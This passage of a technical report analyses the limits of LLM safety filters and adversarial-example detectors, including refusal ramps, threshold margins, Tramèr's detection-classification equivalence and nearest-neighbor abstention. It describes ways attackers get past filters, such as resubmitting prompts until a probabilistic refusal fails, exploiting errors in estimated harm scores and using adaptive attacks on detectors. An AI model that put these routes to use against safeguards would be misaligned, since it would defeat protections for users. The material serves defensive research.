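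A system must also decide when to abstain, so the objection applies in principle, but it matters very little for text. Lamport explains that computers have this problem when they read a signal while it is changing. Once a bit is in memory, its voltage lies in one of two separate ranges, so decisions based on it no longer start from a continuous input. A filter receives a prompt as stored symbols, computes a number and compares it with a cutoff, and this comparison always finishes. Systems that take in live video face the problem when they convert the signal to digital form, but with good circuit design, the chance of having no decision falls exponentially with the time allowed.

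### Putting refusal next to the threshold

Making ⊥ an isolated point is only one way to add it to the space of prompts. Another is to shrink all the unsafe prompts to a single point, ⊥, and leave each safe prompt where it is. This map is continuous because safe prompts that approach the threshold now approach ⊥. On the line from 0 to 1 with τ = 0.5, the new space is the line from 0 to 0.5, with ⊥ at 0.5. The map is then min(x, 0.5), which is a familiar rewriter, except that an output of 0.5 now means "refuse".

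This defense is continuous, preserves every safe prompt and never answers an unsafe one. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the harm score is no longer continuous, as the theorem requires. Safe prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on converge to ⊥, so a continuous score would have to give ⊥ exactly 0.5, and a refusal would count as a threshold failure. If refusals are harmless and score 0, the score drops from almost 0.5 to 0 at ⊥.

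The system behaves identically under both descriptions, so the choice between them is partly a convention. The island seems the better description for a user, to whom a full answer and no answer are not similar outcomes. The other description shows how refusal handles an unsafe region surrounded by safe prompts, where a continuous rewriter has to send some prompt to the most harmful point. If the unsafe region is a disc, shrinking it to a point leaves a disc with ⊥ at the center. The rewriter must still send some prompt to the center, but the result is now a refusal.

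Lamport applied the same topology to an airplane flying toward a balloon. If the plane passes east of the balloon when it starts far enough east, and likewise for west, above and below, then some starting position leads to a collision. This depends on the plane being unable to stop, just as the rewriter's failure depends on having to output a prompt. Lamport contrasts the plane with a driver who approaches a tree in the middle of the road and is allowed to stop. The driver never hits the tree, but might sit in front of it for a very long time.

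### Refusing with a probability

A system can also refuse a prompt x with probability p(x) and otherwise pass it to the model unchanged. Because p(x) can take any value from 0 to 1, the system can shift gradually from answering to refusing.

Suppose the refusal probability p is continuous and equals 0 on every safe prompt. Some threshold prompt z is a limit of safe prompts, so p(z) = 0 and the system always answers z. If p changes by at most s per unit of distance, the system refuses a prompt at distance r from z with probability at most s·r. With s = 100, it answers any unsafe prompt within 0.001 of z at least 90% of the time. A rewriter can do better on these prompts because it may be able to move them slightly below the threshold.

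*Stochastic Impossibility*, the project's page on randomized defenses, names a refusal probability that jumps at a threshold as the way out. A ramp is another. It keeps p continuous but starts refusing before the threshold, over a band of harm scores of width w:

- p(x) = 0 if f(x) ≤ τ − w
- p(x) = (f(x) − τ + w)/w if f(x) lies between τ − w and τ
- p(x) = 1 if f(x) ≥ τ.

This system never answers an unsafe prompt. Centering the ramp on τ would spread the uncertainty across safe and unsafe prompts, but attackers could then get answers to some unsafe prompts by resubmitting them. If the system refuses an unsafe prompt 90% of the time and makes a new random draw at each attempt, the probability of at least one answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Resubmitting also helps honest users in the band. A safe prompt with a 50% chance of refusal has an 87.5% chance of being answered within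 three attempts.

The price is that the system refuses some safe prompts. Take f(x) = x on the line from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.5, w = 0.1 and prompts spread evenly. The band from 0.4 to 0.5 holds 10% of all prompts, and the system refuses half of these on average. It therefore wrongly refuses 5% of all prompts, which is 10% of the safe ones. Narrower bands cost less:

| Width w | Slope of p | Share of safe prompts refused | Chance of refusing a prompt that scores 0.499 |
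|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

As w shrinks toward 0, the loss vanishes and the slope grows without limit. Once a system can refuse at random, requiring continuity therefore causes almost no loss unless there is also a limit on the slope.

The ramp doesn't contradict the theorem for randomized defenses, because it changes the average harm score of some safe prompts. If a refusal scores 0, a prompt at 0.45 now averages 0.225, and prompts just below 0.5 average close to 0. The system is almost useless for the few safe prompts nearest the threshold because it nearly always refuses them.

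### The cost of a slope limit

If p can change by at most s per unit of distance, and the system must refuse every unsafe prompt with certainty, then p is at least 1 − s·r at a distance r from the nearest unsafe prompt. A policy that refuses with exactly this probability, or never where that number is negative, satisfies the slope limit. No policy that satisfies the limit and stops every unsafe prompt can refuse less. On the line, this policy is the ramp with w = 1/s, so the refusal figures in the table are the lowest possible for those slopes.

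On a rough map, a system can have to refuse safe prompts much more often. Munshi and colleagues found safe and unsafe cells mixed together on GPT-OSS-20B. Of the 227 cells that their search filled, 146 scored above 0.5, and small changes to a prompt could flip the outcome. Neighboring cells are 0.04 apart, so with s = 10, p can fall by only 0.4 between them, and a system must refuse at least 60% of the time in a safe cell next to an unsafe one. With s = 25, it can always answer in the safe cell, as long as no unsafe prompt lies between the two.

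Bhatt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the size of the band between τ − w and τ that shows why a ramp always affects some safe prompts. If f has Lipschitz constant L on an n-dimensional space and some prompt scores exactly τ − w/2, the volume of the band is at least

Vₙ·(w/(4L))ⁿ,

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Within a distance of w/(4L) of that prompt, the score can change by at most w/4. All of those prompts therefore score between τ − 3w/4 and τ − w/4, and the ramp refuses each of them with a probability between 25% and 75%.

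This bound is often far too low to be informative. In one dimension, with L = 1 and w = 0.1, it gives 0.05, half the band's true length. In ten dimensions, the same values give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The band's volume also matters less to a designer than how often people send prompts that fall in it. A wide ramp does little harm if such prompts are rare, but even a narrow one does a lot if many harmless requests fall close to the threshold.

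### A test with known scores

Bhatt and colleagues also tested six discontinuous defenses on their largest map of GPT-3.5 Turbo. These defenses rewrite prompts instead of refusing them. Each has a reach, which is the maximum number of grid steps it can move a cell. With a reach of eight steps, the defense essentially sends each unsafe cell to the nearest safe one.

| Reach in grid steps | Estimated K | Cells still unsafe |
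|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.00 | 66 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 55 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 47 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 29 |
| 5 | 8.60 | 3 |
| 8 | 8.60 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.60 | 0 |

With enough reach, the jumping defense leaves no unsafe cells on the map. The sideways defense left 68 cells unsafe on the same map, but nobody would deploy it, so comparing the two exaggerates the value of jumping.

Reach is a simpler explanation for the improvement than K, the limit on how fast the defense changes, since a defense that can move a cell further is more likely to find a safe one. Bhatt and colleagues connect the improvement to K. Their page *Defense Dilemma* describes a trade-off in which a small K leaves a region of unsafe prompts and a large K leaves a wide band of prompts that the defense cannot push far below τ, but this doesn't explain these numbers. The steepness condition for a guaranteed unsafe region, G > ℓ(K + 1), holds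 only if K is below G/ℓ − 1. Both G and ℓ are 23.63 here, so the limit is 0, and every defense in the table exceeds it. The count also fell from 55 to 47 while K stayed at 3.61, and from 3 to 0 while K stayed at 8.60.

The formula for persistent unsafe cells still identified one cell for each of the six defenses, and each defense made that cell safe. Bhatt and colleagues correctly do not count this as a counterexample, because a defense that moves a cell on the boundary is not continuous. For the same reason, however, these six tests provide no evidence for the theorem.

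A hard refusal needs no reach, so on this map it would refuse the 66 unsafe cells and answer the other 16, however far apart they were. But the sweep reused stored scores, so each defense in effect had access to how harmful every cell was. A defense with this information can unsurprisingly remove every unsafe cell.

### When the harm score is an estimate

In practice, a filter has only an estimate of the harm score, written f̂(x). The page *Meta-Theorem* reduces the project's impossibility results to one line of set theory. If a defense leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and the set of prompts it leaves unchanged is not exactly the safe set, it must leave some unsafe prompt unchanged. Similarly, unless the prompts that a filter lets through are exactly the safe ones, it refuses something safe or lets through something unsafe. An estimate will rarely produce an exact match, so the designer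 has to choose which error to allow.

Suppose that the estimate is never wrong by more than η, on any prompt. Then the designer can rule out unsafe answers by refusing early:

refuse x if f̂(x) ≥ τ − η.

An unsafe prompt has a true score of at least τ, so its estimate is at least τ − η, and the system refuses it. If the system refuses a safe prompt, the estimate is at least τ − η, so the true score is at least τ − 2η. With τ = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the system refuses at an estimate of 0.45 or above and answers every prompt with a true score below 0.4. No rule based only on the estimate f̂ and η can safely refuse fewer prompts, because a prompt with an estimate of 0.45 might have a true score of 0.5.

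Bhatt and colleagues make a similar calculation for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. If fine-tuning changes each harm score by at most 0.02, only prompts within 0.02 of the threshold can switch between safe and unsafe. A filter built for the old model would therefore need a margin of η + 0.02.

These margins can cause many unnecessary refusals. On Munshi and colleagues' map of GPT-5-Mini, the average score was 0.47. Since no score exceeded 0.5, at least roughly 70% of the cells must score 0.4 or higher. With η = 0.1 and an otherwise accurate estimate, the filter would refuse all of them, although none exceeds the threshold. The map contains only the worst prompts from a deliberate search, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals.

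*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a general version of this trade-off for classifiers with two classes. If the boundary between the classes stays fixed, enlarging the region where the classifier abstains always increases errors on clean inputs and reduces errors on altered ones. This follows almost directly from counting abstentions as errors on clean inputs but not on altered inputs. The result also assumes that both clean and altered inputs occur in the added region. If clean inputs never fall there, abstaining adds no errors on clean inputs, so a good abstention region covers inputs that attackers use and ordinary users don't.

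The harder problem is finding η, which an estimate that is good on average does not provide. For example, a filter could give the exact harm score for all but one in a million prompts, and give those exceptions a score of 0 even when they are very harmful. Its average error would be at most one in a million, but an attacker who found a harmful exception would get past it even with a margin of 0.4.

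Testing on a random sample has the same weakness as selective risk. If a tester finds no error larger than η on 10,000 random prompts, they can be 95% confident that larger errors affect fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source. That figure does not cover prompts an attacker has searched for.

A known Lipschitz constant for f could bound it between tested prompts, but this would take a much finer grid than that of the large GPT-3.5 Turbo map. Even if every cell in that map had a score, a point midway between four cells would be about 0.028 from each. With a slope of 23.63, its score could differ from theirs by as much as 0.67, which is more than the whole safe range from 0 to 0.5. Reducing η to 0.05 would require cells about 13 times closer together, or about 180 times as many cells in two dimensions. Each further dimension would multiply the number of cells by another 13.

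Learning methods can do better than a grid when the problem has a simple structure, but there is no general guarantee. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves this for targets that a common type of neural network can represent. For every training method, the number of training samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy on every input grows exponentially with the network's depth and input dimension. This is a worst-case result about a whole class of targets, so a particular harm score might be easier to learn, but a designer would need a reason to believe that.

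It is easier to guarantee that a filter behaves consistently. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, added an extra class, ⊥, to an image classifier to represent abstaining. The network computes a score for each class, and a Lipschitz constant limits how fast each score can change. The classifier answers only if its top class would stay ahead after the worst possible change within a distance ε. Suppose the two best classes score 3 and 1, and each score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.2, so the classifier answers. With ε = 0.6, it can shrink by 2.4, more than the gap of 2, so the classifier abstains.

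Without the refusal option ⊥, a classifier that uses more than one label cannot keep its label constant around every input, because some inputs lie next to a boundary between labels. Leino and colleagues avoid this by making the classifier abstain in a strip along each boundary. Its preferred class then stays the same within a distance ε of every input it answers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their method correctly classified 63% of images with this guarantee at ε = 1.58.

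The guarantee applies to the classifier's scores, which can be stable but wrong. If a harm filter confidently labels an unsafe prompt as safe, the guarantee ensures that it scores "safe" above "unsafe" for every prompt within ε, including any other unsafe ones. An attacker can then aim for a whole neighborhood of prompts instead of a single one.

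## Is detecting an attack easier than answering correctly under attack?

Detection is easier, but by less than it seems. Many researchers assumed it was easier because a system that abstains when it detects an attack doesn't have to work out the right answer. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, given enough computing time, a system that can detect perturbations of size up to ε can be turned into one that answers correctly under perturbations of size up to ε/2. Many limits on systems that must always answer therefore also apply, at twice the perturbation size, to systems that may abstain.

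### Robust risk with and without abstention

Tramèr compares a classifier h, which always gives a label, with a detector g, which gives either a label or ⊥. In both cases, an attacker may replace a clean input x, whose correct label is y, with any input within distance ε of x.

The classifier is robust on x if it gives the label y to every input within ε of x, including x itself. Its *robust risk* is the share of clean inputs on which it is not robust:

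R(h, ε) = P(some x′ within ε of x has h(x′) ≠ y)

The detector is robust on x if it answers x correctly and, on every other input within ε, either answers y or abstains:

R⊥(g, ε) = P(g(x) ≠ y, or some x′ within ε of x has g(x′) equal to neither y nor ⊥)

R⊥ combines the natural and adversarial errors of Laidlaw and Feizi, counting an input once if it fails in either way. Like their measures, it does not penalize abstentions that an attacker provokes. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust risk.

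### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that g is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. Tramèr uses g to build a classifier h, which receives x̂ and works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g answers, give the same answer.
2. If g abstains, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g answers, and give that answer.
3. If the search finds nothing, guess.

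An answer from step 1 is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x, and g gives no wrong answers there. In step 2, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g answers x. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but

dist(x, x′) ≤ dist(x, x̂) + dist(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so g's answer on x′ is also correct. The classifier never has to guess on such an x. It is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever g is robust at ε, which means that

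R(h, ε/2) ≤ R⊥(g, ε).

Suppose that all cats lie at 0 on a line and all dogs at 10. A detector answers "cat" up to 1 and "dog" from 9 upward, and abstains in between. It is robust at ε = 7, since an attacker can move a cat only as far as 7, where the detector still abstains. If the attacker can move inputs only half as far, a cat can reach 3.5. A classifier built from the detector then searches from 0 to 7, where the only answer the detector gives is "cat", so it answers "cat" too. At ε = 5, no classifier that must always answer can be robust on both animals, because an attacker can move either of them to 5. The detector is still robust because it can abstain there.

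Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Two flipped bits cannot turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message, because after two errors 000 might arrive as 011, which is closer to 111. Step 2 of Tramèr's classifier corrects inputs in much the same way, treating those that g answers as the valid messages.

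### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reverse construction starts from a classifier h that is robust at ε/2. The detector g runs h on its input and abstains if h gives a different label to any point within ε/2. If h is robust on an input x with true label y, g answers x correctly. Suppose an attacker moves x to some x̂ within ε. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, and h labels it y because h is robust on x. So either h also labels x̂ as y, or g abstains. Therefore R⊥(g, ε) ≤ R(h, ε/2).

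Tramèr states both results for every measure of distance, but the second proof needs a midpoint between two inputs, which may not exist for text. Suppose "cat" and "car" are both clean inputs with different labels. A classifier can be robust at half an edit, because no other string is that close, but no detector can classify both words correctly and be robust at one edit. This problem doesn't arise for even numbers of edits, and it doesn't affect the first construction, which doesn't use midpoints.

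On clean inputs, the classifier built from a detector keeps all of the detector's correct answers. The detector built from a classifier abstains on every clean input that lies too close to a boundary, so its clean accuracy can fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to test whether published claims are plausible. Image researchers often measure ε as the largest change to any color value, where 8/255 means eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. For example, a claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that there is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known figure for a classifier trained without outside data was about 79%.

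That benchmark has since risen. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these two figures. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced this model, also tested a smaller network, whose accuracy at 4/255 was slightly more than halfway from its accuracy at 8/255 to its clean accuracy. The same proportion would put the record model at about 85%. A claim of 90% would still be surprising, but much less so than in 2022.

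A harder test today would be a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255, which implies a classifier with 90% at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimated that current training methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach roughly that level, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of them no longer fitted their original labels. Abstaining seems the right response to such an image, and R⊥ allows it, while R requires the original label.

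Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, adding up the error rates where a paper gave them only separately. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, wrongly rejected up to 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. This estimate is cautious because an image that fails in two ways counts twice. The figures are for alterations of up to 4.0 in Euclidean distance, whereas the best classifier had a robust accuracy of only 10% against alterations of up to 2.0.

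In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier better than the best known one, though some of the gaps were too small to be very suspicious. One ImageNet detector implied 7% accuracy under attack, against a record of 5%. At the other extreme, a detector for handwritten digits claimed at least 74% at a distance where the best classifier scored 0%. The attacker's budget there exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap in a clean image of another digit, which the detector is supposed to answer. This claim was therefore close to impossible.

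Most of these papers had not tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already shown why this matters by defeating all ten detectors they examined. One detector added an "adversarial" class to a digit classifier and caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original network. When they attacked the new network directly, every attack succeeded, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. The same detector appears in Tramèr's audit with a claimed robust accuracy of at least 98%.

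Newer detectors still depend on patterns in known attacks. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for an unusually large jump between consecutive layers of a network. On average, they found one in 88% of attacked inputs and 4% of harmlessly transformed ones. They also tested adaptive attacks. Such tests are essential because robust risk depends on the worst input within ε, and an attacker can search for an input that doesn't produce such a jump. *Learning to Verify* (2026) proposes another detector but still says detection may be as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows the whole defense.

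Certified defenses come with a proof that no attack within ε can succeed, so weak attacks cannot inflate their scores. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021:

| Perturbation size | Classifier's certified accuracy | Detector's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | not compared |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | not compared | 32% |

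The detector's accuracy at 8/255 is within two points of the classifier's at 4/255, and its accuracy at 16/255 is within one point of the classifier's at 8/255. This fits the theorem, although two comparisons are not much evidence. When both were tested at 8/255, the option to abstain raised accuracy by four points.

### Which limits also apply to detectors

Suppose every classifier provably has a robust risk of at least 30% at distance ε. A detector with a robust risk below 30% at 2ε could be turned into a classifier with a robust risk below 30% at ε, so no such detector exists. This argument works for any limit that covers all classifiers, however slow they are.

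One such limit is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, on a task they described, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. The theorem extends this limit to detectors at 2ε. Tramèr writes ε/2 instead, which doesn't follow. In the example with cats at 0 and dogs at 10, no classifier is robust on both at a distance of 5, but a detector can be, and it would then also be robust at 2.5.

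For this task, a direct argument gives a stronger result. One feature of each input matches the label with a fixed probability, say 95%, and many weak features together nearly determine the label. The attacker can reverse all the weak features, so that they look like those of the other class, but cannot change the strong one. The strong feature then disagrees with the weak ones in 95% of attacked inputs. A detector could abstain whenever they disagree, but 5% of clean inputs show the same conflict. If its clean accuracy is 99%, it can abstain or err on at most a fifth of those. It therefore gives the wrong answer on at least four fifths of the attacked inputs with this conflict, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. The same limit applies to classifiers, so abstention gains nothing here, not even the factor of two.

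Limits on learning from too little data also apply to detectors. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for some simple tasks, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an ordinary one, regardless of computing power. Tramèr's construction turns a trained detector into a robust classifier without further training examples, so if a given number of examples is too few for a classifier that is robust at ε, it is also too few for a detector that is robust at 2ε.

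Shafahi and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions for classes that spread widely over a sphere or a cube, and Fawzi and colleagues (2018) proved the same for data that a smooth function generates from random numbers. Both results cover every classifier. Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance at which a label changes, so treating ⊥ as another label is not enough to extend their result, because a change from the correct label to ⊥ is harmless. Tramèr's construction avoids this problem because it produces a classifier that never abstains. It also works one input at a time, so it covers limits that apply to a single class, such as those of Shafahi and colleagues.

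An example constructed for this report shows that abstention helps little against limits of this kind. Each input is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and its label is the sign of the first number. A classifier that outputs this sign is robust at distance ε only on inputs whose first number is more than ε from 0. A detector can do better by abstaining when the first number is within ε/2 of 0, which makes it robust on all other inputs.

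| Distance ε | Robust accuracy of the classifier | Robust accuracy of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 13.4% |
| 6 | practically 0% | 0.27% |

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard result about how quickly regions grow when expanded, implies that no other rule can beat these figures on both classes at once. A list of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has a typical Euclidean length of about 55. Changes of size 3 and 6 are both small by comparison, so the detector fails under small changes almost as surely as the classifier does.

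Whether such limits affect real data depends on how widely the data are spread. Handwritten digits evidently don't meet the conditions for these limits in any strong form, since Tramèr reports a digit classifier with 94% robust accuracy when an attacker can change every pixel by a quarter of its range.

### Hardness of computation does not transfer

The classifier in Tramèr's proof may take too long to run to be practical. Its second step searches a region of a space with thousands of dimensions, and no known method can do this reliably for a neural network. An efficient detector could therefore exist even where a theorem rules out any *efficient* robust classifier.

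Detecting an error can take much less computation than correcting it. Suppose a 1,000-bit message comes with a check value that changes unpredictably whenever the message does. Testing for tampering takes a single calculation, but undoing ten flipped bits by trial and error could take about 2.6 × 10²³ attempts, the number of ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000. An error-correcting code would avoid this search, but natural images don't have one built in.

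The distinction also matters for attackers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes earlier work that used digital signatures to build classifiers that withstand every attacker with realistic computing power, though no classifier for the same task withstands an unlimited one. A detector that answers only correctly signed inputs could have the same property. Forged inputs that fool it would exist, but no realistic attacker could find them. Tramèr's classifier searches exhaustively, so it might find one and give the wrong answer. The proof therefore needs every answer the detector gives within ε to be correct, even on inputs that no attacker could find.

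This leaves a gap in the audit, because a detector might stop all practical attacks without implying even a slow robust classifier. Tramèr treats the published results as estimates of the worst case, which they might not be. But most of the detectors use simple statistical tests on a network's features. Nobody has given a reason to think that inputs that fool these tests are hard to find, and Carlini and Wagner found some with ordinary optimization.

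A related objection is that record accuracy need not be surprising in a classifier too slow to run in practice. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain much robustness from extra computing time alone. On CIFAR-10, standard methods reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to be generalizing from limited data. This argument makes the 12 claims suspicious but doesn't refute them.

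### What a factor of two is worth

Doubling the perturbation size can make a large difference. An attacker who can change every pixel of a handwritten digit by half its range can turn any digit into the same gray square, so no classifier could be right much more than a tenth of the time. A detector can abstain on the gray square, and the existence of the 94% classifier above implies that a detector with about 94% robust accuracy exists at this distance.

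The gain comes at the expense of clean inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi had proved a more flexible form of Tramèr's second construction in 2019, in which the detector abstains within any chosen distance r of a boundary between labels. Its natural error is the share of clean inputs that the original classifier gets wrong or that lie within r of a boundary. Its adversarial error is at most the same share calculated with ε − r instead of r. The small network in *MeanSparse* shows what this would mean at ε = 8/255, if its measured accuracies are exact and the detector can find every boundary:

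| Abstains within | Clean images answered correctly | Images on which an attacker can force a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 84.6% | 50.9% |
| 2/255 | 77.7% | at most 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 68.9% | at most 31.1% |
| 6/255 | 59.0% | at most 22.3% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | at most 15.4% |

The middle row shows Tramèr's construction, which raises robust accuracy from 49.1% to at least 68.9%, but the system now fails to answer almost a third of clean images correctly. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm false abstentions do.

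A better choice of abstention region can improve the trade-off that Al Makdah and colleagues proved, but cannot remove it while the boundary between labels stays fixed. In the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the boundary itself moves and the classifier makes more mistakes. For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues also showed that in the best region, a small extension must prevent the same number of errors under attack per correct clean answer lost, whichever edge is extended. In their example with two overlapping classes, abstaining on a very small region at the boundary prevents about 1.1 errors under attack for each correct clean answer lost, and this ratio falls as the region grows.

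The search for boundaries remains the practical obstacle. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider that Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to deploy, and they replace the search with a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. A successful attack must push the input across a boundary, so the gap between the two highest scores has to shrink to zero and open up again in favor of a wrong label. If the gap can change by at most 2 over a distance ε, the gaps before and after an attack within that distance add up to at most 2. A detector that abstains whenever the gap is 1 or less will therefore catch every such attack that succeeds on an input whose original gap was above 1.

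For standard networks, no useful limit of this kind is known, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one around each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested, but the formal guarantee covered only 62 to 82% of them. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, one detector also wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network against attacks reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. That still limits robust accuracy with abstention to 67.8%. The best classifier in *MeanSparse* reaches 87.28% at the same distance without abstaining, though with a much larger network.

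## When does abstention make an impossible guarantee possible?

Abstention helps most when an attacker can send inputs far from the system's training data. A system that must always answer has to guess on these inputs, and the attacker can exploit its guesses. Researchers have proved this in two settings. In one, the attacker can move an input's internal representation any distance, but only in a random direction. In the other, the attacker can submit any inputs, but the system receives the whole batch before deciding which ones to answer.

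### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last step uses this list to choose a label. A tiny change to the image can move the representation a long way. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) studies an extreme version of this problem. The attacker, who knows the whole system, is given a random line through the representation and may move the representation to any point on that line. The correct label stays the same because the image has hardly changed. If the attacker could also choose the line's direction, no defense would work, because the attacker could move a cat's representation exactly onto a dog's.

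The same model fits some cases of people gaming a score. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, a rating system for employers uses the ratio of managers to associates, which a company can change at will by handing out new job titles. The designer doesn't know in advance which way such changes will move a company's features.

Balcan and colleagues proved that every classifier that must always answer, and that uses at least two labels, has a weak class. On nearly all inputs of that class, the attacker wins with a probability of at least almost 1/2. In outline:

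1. Draw a huge ball around the data in the space of representations. At least one label, say "cat", covers no more than half of its volume.
2. Draw a ball of the same size around the representation of some cat. The two balls are so large compared with the distance between their centers that they overlap almost completely. A random point in the new ball therefore has a label other than "cat" with a probability of at least almost 1/2.
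3. Picking a random point in this ball and heading toward it gives a random direction. So with a probability of at least almost 1/2, a random direction leads to a wrong label, and the attacker stops there.

The proof relies heavily on the attacker being able to move an input any distance. In 512 dimensions, two balls overlap by 99% only if their radius is about 900 times the distance between their centers. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would limit such movements. But a much smaller movement is often enough. If a flat boundary separates the two classes, almost every line crosses it, so the attacker nearly always wins, whichever class the input belongs to.

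Bending the boundary can protect one class, but only by exposing the other. The best that a classifier can guarantee for both is that an attack along a random line fails half the time. In a simple case that achieves this, all cats sit at one point in three-dimensional space and all dogs at another. The classifier divides the space into planes that all contain the line through both points, like the panels of a revolving door, and labels half of these planes "cat" and half "dog". A random line through the cats' point stays within one plane, and half the time that plane is labeled "cat", so the attacker finds no wrong label. The same holds for dogs. Nobody would want this classifier, though, because in the other half of the directions the smallest movement fools it.

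The impossibility also depends on the attack being able to go in any direction. An attacker who can change only one coordinate, by any amount, is much weaker. If all positive examples are at (1, 1, 1) and all negative ones are at (−1, −1, −1), a majority vote among the signs of the three coordinates is always right without abstaining.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Balcan and colleagues propose a defense that uses a nearest-neighbor rule with a cutoff. The system stores the representations of m labeled training examples. For each new input, it finds the nearest stored example and gives that example's label if the distance is less than t. Otherwise it abstains.

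To cause an error, the attacker now has to land within t of a training example from a wrong class. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest such example, and suppose that t is smaller than r. In a space with N dimensions, the chance that a random line passes within t of a point at distance r or more is at most (t/r)^(N−1). Adding this up over all the training examples bounds the attacker's chance of success:

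m·(t/r)^(N−1).

This guarantee is weak in three dimensions. With t/r = 0.1, each wrong-class example adds up to 1%, so 100 of them bring the bound to 100%, which guarantees nothing. In 512 dimensions, with 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ even at t/r = 0.9. But it rises steeply as t approaches r. It is just under 1% at t/r = 0.97 and exceeds 100% at 0.98.

More training data can hurt the defense. If the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, the wrong-class examples can surround an input so densely that every line runs into one of them. Balcan and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the examples in that case. They also extend the guarantee to attackers who can move anywhere in a random plane or larger random subspace, as long as the subspace's dimension is much smaller than N.

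It matters where the system abstains. Leino and colleagues and Tramèr have it abstain in a strip along the boundary between labels, but an attacker who can move an input any distance can move it past the strip. The nearest-neighbor rule instead abstains everywhere except close to the training data, so it abstains on nearly all of the space.

The system must still answer clean inputs, which requires the data to form tight clusters. Two representations in the same ball of radius t/2 are at most t apart, so the system answers essentially every input in a ball that contains at least one training example. If 100 such balls each hold 1% of the clean inputs, about 1,150 random training examples are enough to put at least one in every ball with 99.9% probability.

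Without tight clusters, the defense can need an enormous number of examples. Balcan and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how many dimensions the data effectively fill. If the data fill ten dimensions and extend over ten times the cutoff distance, the bound requires more than 10¹³ examples. The defense therefore works best when the space has many dimensions, so that random lines rarely hit anything, but the data occupy only a small part of it.

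Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 images, using 512-dimensional representations from contrastive learning, a method that trains a network to place similar images close together. Unlike the self-supervised version, the supervised version uses labels to decide which images are similar. For some tests, they first deleted training images that were too close to an image of another class.

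| Representations | Rule | Attacks that succeed | Abstentions on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | Linear classifier, always answers | 100% | 0% |
| Self-supervised | Cutoff 3.0, no deletions | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Self-supervised | Cutoff 3.0, deletions within 2.7 | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Supervised | Linear classifier, always answers | 100% | 0% |
| Supervised | Cutoff 2.0, no deletions | 33.4% | 0.0% |
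| Supervised | Cutoff 2.0, deletions within 2.0 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

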